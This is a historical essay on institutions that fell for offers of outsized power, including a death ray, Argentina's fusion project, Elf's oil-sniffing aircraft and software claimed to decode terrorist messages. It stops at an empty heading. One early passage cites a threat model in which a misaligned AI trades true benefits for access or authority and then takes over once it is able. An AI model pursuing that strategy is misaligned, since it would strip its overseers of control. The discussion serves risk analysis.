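# Why capable institutions fall for offers of outsized power, and what this means for AI

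## What is an offer of outsized power, and who makes one?

In the spring of 1924, the English inventor Harry Grindell Matthews offered the British government a "death ray" that he claimed could stop the engines of enemy aircraft. The Air Ministry promised to pay him £1,000 immediately if he could stop a small petrol engine that it would supply. He refused the test and went abroad.

An offer of outsized power promises an institution far more wealth, military strength or control than its rivals have, in return for money, access, trust or authority. The British government did not buy the death ray, but other institutions have paid for things that did not work. The French oil company Elf Aquitaine spent millions on aircraft that would supposedly detect oil. American intelligence officials acted on software from a contractor, Dennis Montgomery, that would supposedly find terrorist messages hidden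 in television broadcasts. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and conceivably AI systems themselves, can also make such offers by promising a government a lead over all its rivals.

The largest gain anyone can promise is a decisive advantage (often called a "decisive strategic advantage" in writing on AI), a lead so large that rivals could no longer effectively resist whoever holds it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, illustrate this with two countries that both have nuclear weapons. Peace is stable while each can destroy the other, but not if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Most offers promise less. A working death ray would have protected British cities from bombers, an enormous gain in 1924, but it would not by itself have left France or Germany helpless.

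### The parts of an offer

An offer of outsized power has five parts: the promised gain, the price, the claimed proof, the deadline and the conditions. The death ray had all five, as did the much more expensive nuclear fusion project that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, proposed to President Juan Perón of Argentina in 1948.

The gain is usually something the institution already wants badly. According to Airminded's *The death ray men* (2009), a post on a history blog, the ray was supposed to kill at long range, explode gunpowder and stop engines. The press focused on stopping engines because Britain had an air defence problem. Perón wanted industrial strength. He told journalists in 1951 that Argentina would have plenty of cheap atomic power when "the next war" had exhausted everyone else, according to Papers Past's *Atom Power in Industry*, a news report from Buenos Aires. Stajano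 and Wilson (2011) write in *Understanding Scam Victims* that knowing what people want is enough to con them, even if what they want doesn't exist. Stajano is a computer scientist, and Wilson re-created hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people for a BBC television series. They acknowledge that the series was not a controlled experiment, so their principles are best read as careful description.

Institutions that accept such an offer usually give more than money. Richter received a laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake. *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work* (Mayo, 2004) recalls that he was also appointed Perón's personal representative in the area. Estimates of the project's cost conflict. Mayo gives at least $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, but probably meant modern dollars, since an estimate from the time came to about $15 million. *Proyecto Huemul*, an article from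 the international fusion project ITER, gives close to 250 million in modern euros.

As proof, Grindell Matthews lit a lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine from about 15 yards, in his own laboratory and with his own apparatus. The Air Ministry concluded that nobody could form a definite opinion of the device under those conditions, in a statement that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted (*The "Death Ray"*, Papers Past). The demonstration also fell far short of showing that the device could stop a bomber overhead. Richter's proof was a run on 16 February 1951 in which he reported fusion. When a technician suggested that a tilted photographic plate might explain the reading, Richter declined to repeat the run.

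In 1924, interest from a French buyer put the British government under time pressure. On 22 May, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would test the ray with a view to buying it before a foreign firm or power did (Hansard, 1924). Six days later, another member asked for an assurance that no public money would go to any "blackmailing individual" who threatened to sell abroad. Richter applied similar pressure in Argentina. After a fire in his first laboratory, he demanded a safer site, and when none appeared he toured foreign countries, which Perón's government took as a threat to leave. Stajano and Wilson argue that people under time pressure switch to a way of deciding that involves less reasoning, and that fraudsters create the pressure for that reason.

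Conditions govern who may look, at what, and when. The British terms did not require Grindell Matthews to reveal how his ray worked. Officials wanted to see it stop their engine, after which he would collect his £1,000 and give them 14 days to consider further terms. A wish to protect the invention therefore cannot explain his refusal. He said that he had already given the demonstrations he had agreed to, that the ministry then added a further test, and that waiting 14 days meant dropping the French offer. That is possible, but only he could vouch for the deadline, and it ruled out the one test he did not control.

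### Four kinds of promoter

The promoter is whoever makes the offer. This may be a fraudster, who knows that the thing does not work, or a mistaken inventor, who sincerely believes that it does. It may also be an honest seller who has something that works but promises more than it can deliver, perhaps without noticing that the promise goes beyond the evidence. A fourth kind of promoter is an AI system with aims of its own, though so far this possibility is supported mostly by argument rather than known cases.

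A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a system could be trying to achieve its goals without any malice. If it cannot yet overpower people and strikes a deal that benefits both sides, they expect the deal to hold only until the system is capable of taking over. Unlike the human promoters, the AI could be telling the truth in everything it says about the gain. The new weapon or drug might work well, and the danger would come from the access or authority the institution gave in exchange.

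Even so, the institution can make the same error with all of them by committing itself based on evidence that the promoter controls. A motorcycle engine that stops at 15 yards looks the same to a visiting officer whether the inventor is cheating, fooling himself or has made a real discovery. An honest seller may also use a crook's methods. Stajano and Wilson cite the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who did undercover research among salespeople and found techniques that closely resemble those of fraudsters. They note that limited-time discounts fall somewhere between acceptable marketing and swindle. If anything, a sincere inventor's error may be harder to detect than a fraud, because the inventor isn't lying.

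This is one reason to keep the word "fraud" for cases where someone has established intent. Fraud requires that the promoter meant to deceive, and often nobody knows whether he did, as with Richter. Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported a rough consensus at the time that he might have had promising results on a tiny scale and jumped to a false conclusion. Argentine writers have often called him a con man, and foreign writers a deluded amateur. According to ITER, the physicist Juan Roederer called Richter an impostor in print, but after a colleague objected that some of Richter's ideas seemed new, Roederer conceded that it was "difficult to determine" whether Richter was "a clever impostor or a ...". The government that overthrew Perón arrested Richter for fraud, but it had its own reasons to discredit Perón's projects.

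William Leach, the minister who answered for the Air Ministry in 1924, handled Grindell Matthews's offer of a ray better than most officials handle such offers. He told the House of Commons on 28 May that his department's own people could readily reproduce everything Grindell Matthews had shown them (Hansard, 1924). Yet he declined to call the ray worthless, saying that without proper tests, whether there was anything in it "remains unexplored". This restraint was practical as well as fair. Officials who screen offers only for dishonesty will approve an inventor who is honest but wrong. They can avoid this by testing whether the ray stops an engine, which doesn't require them to judge the inventor's character.

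### How an institution differs from a private victim

Most research on fraud concerns private people who lose their own savings, so it applies only partly to institutions, which have experts and procedures that individuals lack. These protections worked in 1924, when officials from the Air Ministry, the Admiralty and the War Office attended the investigation and reached a unanimous view at almost no cost.

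Argentina also had experts, but Perón had quarrelled with its leading physicists. According to Mayo, who was a physics student in Argentina at the time, Perón was reluctant to ask them about Richter and strongly inclined to believe in any German scientist's project. Mayo thinks the affair would never have happened if the government had first consulted qualified local scientists. He is hardly a neutral witness, but the way the project ended supports him. In September 1952, four years after Richter first met Perón, a small committee that included the physicist José Balseiro spent four days watching demonstrations on the island. It concluded that the temperatures were far too low for fusion, and the government closed the project soon afterwards.

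Perón was the project's sponsor, the person inside an institution who backs an offer and whose standing comes to depend on it. Private victims have no sponsor, since they answer mainly to themselves. A sponsor spends other people's money, so a failed purchase may cost them nothing personally, but admitting the failure may end their career. Perón was an extreme case because nobody in the government stood above him.

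Institutions can also easily divide responsibility until nobody holds it. During the death ray debate, a member of Parliament asked whether the Admiralty had earlier paid Grindell Matthews £25,000 for a way to steer vessels by wireless, and whether that money had been wasted. The answer would have been useful evidence about the inventor's record, but Leach replied that he could not answer for another department and that the payment came before his government took office.

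Governments also fear that if they refuse an offer, a rival will accept it and use the weapon against them. People who turn down a dubious investment don't usually have this worry. The same member asked whether ministers were quite certain that the ray had no value and, if so, what they were doing to keep it out of foreign hands. There was no reason to guard a worthless ray, but the question shows that this fear can persist even when a device is dismissed. For an institution with rivals, refusing carries a risk, and a promoter can point to that risk without proving anything about the device.

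Stajano and Wilson also cite the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who judged police and military organisations to be easier targets than most because of their ingrained respect for rank. Mitnick had once obtained confidential records from a law enforcement agency by impersonating a policeman, but his view is one practitioner's opinion, and Stajano and Wilson did not test it.

Finally, an institution such as a government can classify its mistakes. Private victims often stay silent too, from shame or, as Stajano and Wilson note, because the scheme drew them into something illegal. Perón announced Richter's success to the world's press, but when the project collapsed, Physics Today's *End of a Project* could report it only as an "officially unconfirmed story from Buenos Aires".

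### What the record leaves out

To judge a new offer, it would help to know the base rate, which is the share of offers of that kind that turn out to be real. These figures are scarce because someone has to count the refusals. The best come from the First World War, when governments invited the public to send in ideas. Scott (1920) collected the numbers below in *Naval Consulting Board of the United States*, the official history of a panel of inventors and engineers under Thomas Edison. The U.S. Navy also puts its own total at more than 110,000 ideas.

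| Who received the ideas | Ideas received | What came of them |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy and its consulting board | about 110,000 | about 110 good enough for a committee, 1 put into production |
| US Army inventions section | 25,000 | 25 of value |
| French administration of inventions | 35,313 | 781 worked out in detail and ready to apply |
| British board of invention and research | about 53,000 | no figures on adoption |

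The only American idea that reached production was the Ruggles Orientator, which the National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* describes as a simulated pilot's seat on gimbals for training airmen. It was useful, but it did not provide outsized power.

The French rate of about 2 per cent and the American army's 0.1 per cent are not directly comparable, because "of value", "ready to apply" and "put into production" are different tests. The Navy's board had no laboratory of its own, and it may have missed ideas that would have worked. Most of the submissions were modest, such as nets and plates to shield ships from torpedoes. The rate for offers of outsized power could well be even lower, but Scott's figures cannot show this.

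For most other periods, even this much is missing. In 2003, Cavicchi tried to trace the papers of the National Inventors Council, which did the same job in the Second World War (*The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files*). The National Archives held them as classified records, two boxes of drawings had disappeared, and officials had destroyed most of the inventors' letters, leaving only those from the end of the alphabet. Public information about the council's work was also skewed toward rejected inventions. Time's *Crackpot Holiday* reported that the council had examined 29,300 inventions and that some of those the Army and Navy accepted had become military secrets. The magazine could still describe the rejects, including a bomb full of skunk musk.

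The cases available to study are mostly those in which an institution accepted an offer, the offer failed, and the failure became public. They show in detail how an institution goes wrong, but not how often, because the quiet refusals and quiet failures are missing. They also cannot establish that a warning sign is reliable. Secrecy and a rival buyer appear repeatedly in the known failures, but they may be just as common among offers that turned out to be real, and without records of those offers the two groups cannot be compared. The death ray is a partial exception because its refusal is on public record, largely because newspapers campaigned so loudly that ministers had to explain themselves in Parliament.

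## What happened when governments and companies accepted such offers?

Elf Aquitaine's purchase of oil-detecting aircraft is unusually well documented because a French state auditor, François Giquel, investigated it in detail. Le Monde (1984) printed his conclusions after the Socialist prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, made them public. The report dates from January 1981, when the conservatives Mauroy replaced were still in power, so its findings are harder to dismiss as a party attack, even though Mauroy had a motive to embarrass his predecessors.

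### How the sniffer planes reached Elf

The inventor, Aldo Bonassoli, was a telephone-company electrician from Ventimiglia in Italy, according to TIME's *France* (1984). The Nation's *Auto Workers and ‘Sniffing Planes’* reports that he called himself a professor of nuclear physics. His partner, Count Alain de Villegas, was a Belgian with an engineering degree and friends in conservative politics across Europe. In the 1960s the two had worked on desalinating water, and when that disappointed them they turned to a machine for finding water underground. After oil prices quadrupled following the Middle East war of October 1973, de Villegas announced that the machine could find oil too.

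Elf badly wanted this to be true. The French state controlled the company, which had little crude oil of its own and risked becoming just a refiner of other companies' oil. A machine that could find oil from the air would have put it ahead of the much larger American and British companies.

The promoters had prominent supporters, including Antoine Pinay, a former prime minister, and Philippe de Weck, president of the Union des Banques Suisses, one of Switzerland's biggest banks. Jean Violet, a lawyer with links to French intelligence, had helped them look for money. Giquel also lists an Italian cardinal and a former Spanish foreign minister among the supporters. He found that Elf accepted whatever these people said about themselves and one another without checking. Elf didn't even ask for the statutes of Fisalma, the Panamanian company that would receive the money. Its managers believed that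 a powerful international group stood behind Fisalma, and learned only in June 1979 that this was untrue. Private detectives also found, far too late, that Bonassoli had not worked at the Milan research institute he claimed as a former employer.

Giquel also noticed that the backers had advanced de Villegas about $8 million between 1969 and 1975, and that their only immediate benefit from the deal with Elf seemed to be getting that money back. If they believed the machine worked, they were giving up a fortune, and Elf could have asked why at the start.

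### The demonstrations

The promoters offered two devices. Delta flew in an aircraft and made a whining noise when it passed over oil. Omega then examined the site from the ground and showed still black-and-white images of the deposit on a small screen.

Bonassoli agreed to demonstrate the devices only if no scientists were present, saying that they might steal his ideas. Elf accepted. Two senior Elf men with technical training, Gilbert Rutman and Paul Alba, still attended the first trials in the spring of 1976 as the company's experts. Both came away believing in the device and never stopped. The ban kept out the people who could judge the claimed physics, and according to Le Monde they stayed out until 1978.

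According to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, the equipment on the early flights sat behind curtains in a twin-engine plane, which flew over oil and gas fields that Elf already knew about. When the plane crossed a producing field, the device flashed and beeped, coloured shapes appeared on a monitor, and a printer produced a map. The map closely resembled the contour map of the same field in Elf's files.

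Elf's observers took this resemblance as proof, but it showed only that the map agreed with existing information, which the promoters could have obtained in other ways. The Nation wondered whether the promoters had spies inside the company. They may not have needed any, because Giquel found that Elf's managers deliberately gave them the company's data on known deposits and old wells.

On the ground, Omega's essential parts stood under a tent, and observers saw only a console in a van some distance away. In a special demonstration for newcomers, someone placed a drawing behind a wall and Omega displayed it on the screen. Bonassoli said he had discovered a new particle and could instruct it to recognise oil or other minerals. Even in late 1978, people who heard this explanation found it fragmentary and not very coherent.

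### Two contracts and no oil

In May 1976 Elf's state holding company, ERAP, signed a first contract and paid 200 million Swiss francs, then worth more than $80 million. The payment was unconditional, so the promoters could keep it even if no one found oil. Pinay and Elf's president, Pierre Guillaumat, told President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing about the project on 2 June. Raymond Barre, the new prime minister, heard of it in October, when Elf needed an exemption from currency controls to send money abroad.

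Very few other people with authority over the money knew about the project. The boards of ERAP and of Elf, which had private shareholders as well as the state, did not learn of it while it was running. The heads of the Treasury and the budget office learned of it in March 1978, almost two years after the first payment. Barre confirmed in a February 1978 letter that Giscard had agreed to keep the board and the supervising ministries uninformed.

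Elf then drilled in southwestern France and South Africa at sites chosen using Delta and Omega, but the wells produced nothing. Elf also took up exploration permits in some countries and surrendered them in others because of the devices' readings, and Giquel suspected that the devices had influenced the company's strategy worldwide.

Albin Chalandon, who succeeded Guillaumat in August 1977, was somewhat sceptical and wanted irrefutable proof from the wells. He didn't get it, but in June 1978, after asking Barre for written authorisation, he signed a second contract at a Swiss château, with Pinay, Violet and several clergymen among the guests. The Nation puts the contract at 250 million Swiss francs, about $130 million, with more to follow if Elf struck oil.

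De Weck's conflicts of interest should have raised concern. De Weck, who vouched for the promoters, was president of both Fisalma, the company that received the money, and the Union des Banques Suisses. In 1978 his bank lent ERAP 200 million Swiss francs. The bank earned interest on the loan, but the French state guaranteed it, so French taxpayers bore the risk.

According to Giquel, two years of dry wells did not settle the matter because drilling was an expensive test that proved very little. A dry well could mean that the device was worthless, or that it worked but still needed adjustment, as the promoters kept saying. A lucky strike would have looked like proof, and Giquel considered in a footnote what might have followed if one well had found oil by chance, or because the promoters had picked a promising site from ordinary geological data.

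Elf could have tested the process more cheaply, for example by sending the plane over a small area whose geology the promoters didn't know and comparing the results with its own records, but it favoured long prospecting campaigns. It also gave nobody the job of finding out whether the process worked. The geologists it assigned to the project were told to cooperate, and the physicists and computer scientists who joined in June 1978 were there to learn how the process worked.

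### The bent ruler

By the end of 1978 Elf's staff were becoming suspicious. They had repeatedly asked to examine the equipment and see its wiring diagrams, but the promoters always said they had mislaid the diagrams. An electronic tube that Bonassoli said he had modified turned out to be identical to those the Japanese manufacturer Hamamatsu supplied. In February 1979 the ministry of industry sent in Jules Horowitz, head of fundamental research at the French atomic energy commission.

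On 24 May 1979 Horowitz asked to see the wall demonstration. According to The Nation, Omega failed twice with other objects before Horowitz suggested a metal ruler. Without telling Bonassoli, he partly broke the ruler and bent it into a V before putting it behind the wall. Omega's screen showed a straight, horizontal ruler.

This test worked because, unlike every earlier demonstration, it could distinguish between two explanations. Omega would show a V if it could detect objects through the wall, but it would show whatever Bonassoli expected to be there if he had prepared the picture in advance. Horowitz only needed to know one fact about the object that Bonassoli did not, so he could run the test without understanding the supposed particle or opening the machine.

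Work continued for only about five weeks after the test. Popular accounts often call this odd, but much of that time went on finding out how the trick worked. Elf's technicians took Omega apart and found two photocopied sheets with the images that had appeared on 24 May. Delta's results came from a prepared tape that the operator could run at will on a video recorder. On 28 June Chalandon ended the contract on terms that Giquel considered fairly favourable to Elf. The two promoters promised to repay 43 million Swiss francs if their fortunes ever improved.

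Some people still believed in the process. Alba told the auditors that nobody could be absolutely sure there had not been "something" in it. He pointed out that Elf had dismantled only the latest machines, and that some good results from the first ones in 1976 and 1977 remained unexplained. That is true, but the promoters had Elf's own data at the time, so the good results hardly need a new particle to explain them.

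### What it cost, and who hid it

The published figures for Elf's loss range from about $60 million to more than $150 million, partly because they measure different things. Le Monde put the full cost at around 800 million francs, roughly $180 million at the exchange rate implied by the auditors' figures. That was nearly as much as Elf's profit for 1976. TIME reported that Elf spent more than $150 million, and The Nation that it lost at least $100 million after recoveries. *Pinay 2*, an article in Lobster, a British magazine about intelligence services, reports that Elf spent $120 million and recovered half. Giquel calculated that about $65 million had stayed with Fisalma, and that Elf had paid a further 47 million francs directly to de Villegas and his Brussels company. He could not trace all of the money. De Villegas seemed to be in serious financial difficulty, and Bonassoli was apparently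 living as modestly as before.

The concealment began well before the failure. ERAP left the Swiss loan out of its accounts and recorded the payments on it as research costs. Other money went through a chain of small subsidiaries, some under borrowed names. A 1984 French Senate finance report called it regrettable that the auditors had sent Parliament Elf's results without correcting them for the hidden spending.

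Giquel discovered the affair in 1979, when he noticed that one item of expenditure had risen from 3 million francs to nearly 200 million in two years. According to The Nation, Giscard told him that military secrets were involved, since Delta might also detect submarines, and let him continue if he kept quiet. Mauroy later said that nobody responsible for French defence had ever taken part in the experiments, which would mean that the government kept Delta secret on military grounds without the military having examined it.

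Only six copies of Giquel's report existed. Three went to Barre and three to a safe at the audit court. The court's president, Bernard Beck, destroyed those three in 1982, shortly before he retired. The satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* broke the story in 1983. Giscard then appeared on television with his own copy to show that the report had not vanished. Barre told Le Monde that he had merely "regularised" an operation launched by others, and called the publication of the report a serious mistake. Bonassoli told TIME that he was still perfecting the device and would not work with the French again.

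### Codes in a news broadcast

American officials accepted a comparable offer in 2003, but much less is certain about what happened. The main account is by the journalist James Risen, who devoted a chapter of his book *Pay Any Price* (2014) to the software developer Dennis Montgomery. Montgomery sued him for defamation, and the judge's decision, *Montgomery v. Risen et al* (Contreras, 2016), summarises both the chapter and Montgomery's denials. What follows is Risen's account unless another source is cited, and Montgomery disputes much of it.

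Montgomery and a financial backer, Warren Trepp, founded the company eTreppid in Nevada. By 2003 it had contracts with the Air Force and the U.S. Special Operations Command for software to recognise objects and faces in drone video. For one demonstration, Montgomery stood in a field outside the office with a toy bazooka while visiting officers watched a screen indoors. The software appeared to recognise the weapon from a great distance.

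Trepp later told the FBI how employees said the tests had worked. Montgomery had asked two of them to wait in an empty office. When he buzzed one of their phones from a phone hidden on him, the employee pressed a key, and a picture of a bazooka appeared on the officers' screen. Montgomery says that the employees lied and that an Air Force report verified the tests. Trepp was in a bitter legal fight with Montgomery when he spoke to the FBI, so his statement is not neutral evidence. Still, the officers had apparently watched from inside eTreppid's building while its staff ran the computers. Like the visitors to Grindell Matthews's laboratory, they therefore could not rule out a trick.

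Montgomery's best-known claim was that his software could extract hidden letters and numbers from the banner on broadcasts by Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. CIA officials visited the company in late 2003 to see the software. Some of the strings began with AF, AA or UA, followed by digits, and others resembled map coordinates. The agency took the letters for airline codes and concluded that al Qaeda was telling its operatives which flights and places it wanted to attack. Montgomery says the CIA came to him with the idea of analysing the broadcasts.

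Whoever had the idea, the officials gave the letters and digits their meaning. A few characters mean little by themselves, but in December 2003 anyone in American intelligence would have read "AA" and a number as a flight. Elf's managers had made a similar mistake when they gave the promoters the maps and were then impressed to see those maps again.

The CIA's own technical staff supported the claim. Donald Kerr, who headed the Directorate of Science and Technology, believed it and persuaded George Tenet, the agency's director, to take it seriously. Just before Christmas, Tenet took President George W. Bush a list of flights from France, Britain and Mexico, and Bush ordered them grounded. A former senior CIA official told Risen that people at a White House meeting the following week briefly but seriously discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic. The account of that discussion comes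 from very few witnesses, possibly only this one.

The groundings are much better established. Tom Ridge, secretary of homeland security at the time, confirmed to NBC News in 2005 that there had been no secret messages. He maintained that raising the alert level had not been a mistake and noted that the analysis was only one of the reasons for it. In 2013 John Brennan, who had run the centre that distributed terrorist threat intelligence in 2003, told a Senate committee in writing that the technology "was determined not to be a source of accurate information".

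### The French check and what followed

The French government wanted to know why its flights could not take off. The CIA eventually had to reveal where the threat information came from, and French officials asked a technology company to reverse-engineer the process. The company concluded that the broadcasts contained too few pixels to hold the supposed bar codes or numbers.

Like Horowitz's ruler, this check required no access to the promoter's secret. The broadcasts were public, and the company could examine how much information they could carry, regardless of what the software did. American officials could have commissioned the same study before grounding any flights, although they would have had only days to complete it, with a possible attack approaching.

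Risen writes that the CIA then tried to forget about Montgomery and never investigated how it had come to believe him. Montgomery says CIA staff were still visiting his offices in late 2004. The Pentagon also kept working with him. Risen infers that CIA officials were reluctant to tell their military colleagues about the episode, so the Defense Department apparently never found out that the CIA distrusted the technology. His explanation is plausible, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

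The story became public through a dispute between Montgomery and Trepp, who fought from 2005 over the proceeds of the government contracts and the software's source code. Montgomery allegedly took the code with him after deleting the company's copies. The FBI investigated, and many of the accusations that Risen later reported came from its interviews. In two of the lawsuits involving Montgomery, the Justice Department, citing national security, obtained orders to keep details of the technology secret.

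This secrecy could mean that the government considered Montgomery's work important, as he has argued, or that the work was worthless and officials were embarrassed. In the Nevada case between Montgomery and his former company, the order the government requested specifically excluded the software, so officials do not seem to have regarded the program as the secret.

### What the courts decided

Montgomery's defamation suit gave him a good opportunity to prove that his software worked. American law required him to show that Risen's factual statements were false. The most direct way to do that was to produce the program, which Risen's lawyers asked for.

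At first Montgomery refused, citing confidentiality and other grounds. Two days before a hearing in August 2015, he gave the FBI hard drives in connection with a separate investigation, and then said they held his only copy of the software. By his own count, the drives contained 51.6 million files. The FBI offered to help find the program if he told it where to look, but he never did. In October he swore that, having searched his memory, he did not believe he had ever had access to the software or had given it to the FBI.

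Contreras ruled for Risen in July 2016. Courthouse News' *Risen Cleared on Labeling CIA Contractor a 'Con Artist'* quotes his finding that the only evidence for the technology was Montgomery's "vague representations" that it worked. Contreras also saw serious reason to doubt that the program was classified. The appeals court agreed in November 2017. In *Dennis Montgomery v. James Risen*, Pillard (2017) wrote that Montgomery had produced "virtually no evidence" that the software functioned. She noted that a Nevada court had earlier fined him $2,500 a day for refusing to hand over the software, and that he settled that case without producing it. Even if the program had been secret, he could have described in detail how it worked or put witness testimony on the record.

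These rulings are narrower than news coverage sometimes implied. The courts held only that Montgomery had failed to prove Risen wrong. They did not find that he had committed fraud, and they did not test the software, because nobody produced it. Pillard acknowledged that placing the burden of proof on the plaintiff protects some false statements that nobody can prove false. But if the software had worked, Montgomery could probably have demonstrated it easily, and he passed up the chance in two lawsuits. That is strong evidence that the software didn't work, though it doesn't show what he believed about it.

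### A fusion laboratory and a chip factory

Ronald Richter, the physicist behind Argentina's fusion project, met Juan Perón through Kurt Tank, a famous German aircraft designer who had moved to Argentina to build jets for the government. Tank's recommendation carried weight even though he had no special competence in nuclear physics. By 1952 the official in charge of the project, Colonel Enrique González, had lost confidence in Richter and resigned. His successor, a naval officer named Pedro Iraolagoitía, also had doubts and pressed for the inspection that ended the work.

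Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, a Chinese company set up in November 2017, promised to build an advanced chip factory in Wuhan's Dongxihu district at a cost of about 128 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion. Such factories already existed. China depended heavily on foreign chips, and local governments were competing to host factories that would change this. A district fund took 10 per cent of the company, and a newly registered Beijing firm with no record in the industry held the other 90 per cent.

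In 2019 the company recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that is the world's leading maker of advanced chips. His name made the venture look far more credible. Late that year, a contractor sued over unpaid bills and a court froze the rights to part of the site. The company still held a ceremony to welcome a chip-printing machine from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, then used the machine as collateral for a bank loan.

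In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project had a large funding gap and might stall. Chiang left that year and later called the experience a nightmare. The district took over the company in November. When the remaining staff were told to leave in early 2021, the factory had produced no commercial chips.

The doubtful claim in this offer was that these particular founders could finance and run a chip factory. Officials could have tested it by checking the founders' experience and requiring the Beijing firm to pay in its share before the district spent anything. A test of the technology, like the bent ruler, could not have exposed the offer, because nobody doubted that chip factories work.

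### People who refused or left

Several potential backers turned down the same promoters and lost little by it. Violet once tried to interest Crosby Kelly, a New York financier, in the water-finding machine. Kelly said he would put up money only after someone had shown that it worked, and the promoters went elsewhere. Carlo Pesenti, an Italian industrialist, paid without that condition, then withdrew at the end of 1975 because of the expense. According to Lobster, the promoters also approached the South African government before Elf, and it was unimpressed.

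Montgomery had similar trouble before he turned to Washington. Pillard, drawing on Risen's chapter, recounts that he offered his software to Hollywood for colouring black-and-white films, and then to Las Vegas casinos for spotting cheats on surveillance tapes. Neither plan succeeded. Years later, with a new backer, he met an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney and tried to interest the Israeli government, again without success.

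Film studios and casinos may have done better than the CIA because they could check the results more easily, rather than because they were shrewder. A studio can look at the coloured film, and a casino can check whether the people on the tape were cheating. An intelligence agency that grounds a flight and then sees no attack cannot easily tell whether it prevented one. Elf could see when a well was dry, but it had agreed to treat each dry well as a sign that the equipment needed adjusting.

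The four cases differ most in their secrecy. Elf, the CIA and Perón all kept qualified people away from the claim for a time, while Wuhan Hongxin's weaknesses lay in its ownership and finances, which officials were free to examine.

| | Elf's sniffer planes | Montgomery's software | Richter's fusion project | Wuhan Hongxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Finding oil from the air | Reading terrorist plans in television broadcasts | Cheap atomic power | Advanced chips made in China |
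| Need | Oil reserves of its own after the 1973 price rise | Warning of the next attack after September 2001 | Industrial strength | Less dependence on foreign chips |
| Endorser | Antoine Pinay and Philippe de Weck | Donald Kerr and other senior CIA technical officials | Kurt Tank | Chiang Shang-yi and the district government |
| Secrecy condition | No scientists at demonstrations, closed machines, boards not informed | Software never produced in court, source at first withheld from France | Isolated island laboratory, local physicists not consulted | None known |
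| First warning | Dry wells | French finding of too few pixels | A technician's doubts about a photographic plate in 1951 | A contractor's lawsuit over unpaid bills in 2019 |
| What ended it | The bent ruler and the dismantling of the machines in 1979 | The French check at the CIA; no clear end at the Pentagon | A four-day inspection in 1952 | Lack of money, then a district takeover and closure in 2020–21 |

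## Why do greed and borrowed authority work on knowledgeable people?

Several of the people who accepted these offers knew the field. Elf's technical experts believed in the sniffer planes, and the CIA's head of science and technology endorsed Montgomery's decoding. Researchers have found that individual victims of investment fraud also often know more about money than the average person, but the evidence is weaker than popular summaries imply, and some studies suggest the opposite.

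### Victims who knew about investing

The best-known evidence comes from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006). The NASD was the body through which American brokers regulated themselves. The foundation's researchers, led by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, telephoned 150 randomly chosen people over 45 and 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud, each with a confirmed loss of at least $1,000. Judging by the published percentages, about 71 of the victims had lost money to investment fraud and about 94 to lottery fraud.

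The researchers expected the investment victims to know less about investing than other people, but the victims did better on eight questions put to everyone. Since many ordinary people never invest, the researchers also compared the victims with 73 non-victims who were probably active investors, judging by their education, income, retirement planning and use of advisers, and the victims still scored higher.

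| Share answering correctly | Investment victims | Likely active investors | All non-victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight questions | 57.8% | 48.3% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Mutual funds do not guarantee a return | 73.2% | 54.8% | 39.3% | 30.9% |
| Bond prices fall when interest rates rise | 53.5% | 35.6% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Spreading investments lowers the risk of loss | 33.8% | 38.4% | 28.7% | 9.6% |

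Nearly three-quarters of the investment victims knew that an ordinary fund cannot guarantee a return, which should make someone wary of a guaranteed fortune. Their lead over the active investors could be chance. If the two groups really knew the same amount, a gap this large would appear about six times in a hundred. The evidence for their lead over non-victims as a whole is much stronger.

The survey also has problems that a larger sample would not fix. The victims answered after losing their money, which may have led some of them to learn about investing. About 78 per cent of the non-victims the researchers approached refused to take part, against 50 per cent of the investment victims. Of the investment victims, 69 per cent had a college degree, compared with 37 per cent of non-victims, so they may have had more money to invest and received more offers. The figures show that a fair amount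 of knowledge was not enough to protect these people, but not that it made them more vulnerable.

The researchers offered three explanations. People may fail to use what they know when they need it. A fraudster may also praise the victim's expertise, which makes it embarrassing to ask a basic question, a technique that Pratkanis and a colleague had earlier called the "expert snare". The third explanation, which the researchers favoured, is that you learn very little about how persuasion works by learning how bonds work.

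The expert snare could well be a bigger problem inside an institution, because an engineer sent as the company's expert looks foolish to the company if they ask a naive question, while a private investor looks foolish only to one salesman. The survey did not test this, but it found that investment victims were more likely than active investors to say they relied on their own experience and knowledge.

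### More thought, same mistake

*The psychology of scams* (2009) studied a different population, the victims of fake lotteries, miracle cures and other frauds sent in bulk by post or email. Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They combined 30 interviews, a computer analysis of 583 fraudulent messages, two questionnaires with 103 and 116 usable replies, and an experiment with 10,000 mock mailings.

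The interviewed victims often knew something about the subject of the fraud. One had dealt with the London Stock Exchange and British brokers, and it did not occur to them that this caller would be any different. Another had no doubts about an alternative-fuel investment because they had worked in the industry. The psychologists concluded that such knowledge can make people overconfident and therefore easier to defraud. This is plausible, but it is based on what a few victims said afterwards, and nobody interviewed comparable stockholders or fuel engineers who had turned the same offers down.

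In the questionnaires, victims reported putting more effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did. This finding rests on only about 35 people who described themselves as victims or near victims. The psychologists thought the difference arose because most people throw a scam letter away at a glance, so they have no effort to report. On this view, people put in effort because the offer interests them, and the effort does not cause the loss.

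Even so, the result suggests that people can work hard on an offer without checking it. One victim recalled in an interview that the fraudsters had encouraged people to look for themselves. The victim visited the website, thought it looked genuine, and was reassured that it matched what the callers had said. But this only compared two statements from the same source. Elf's observers did much the same with the maps.

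Checking with someone outside the deal would have been more useful, but some victims avoided it. One woman kept the offer from her husband because she expected him to call her a fool. The psychologists suspected that such people half knew the offer was bad and did not want to hear it confirmed.

### When knowledge helped

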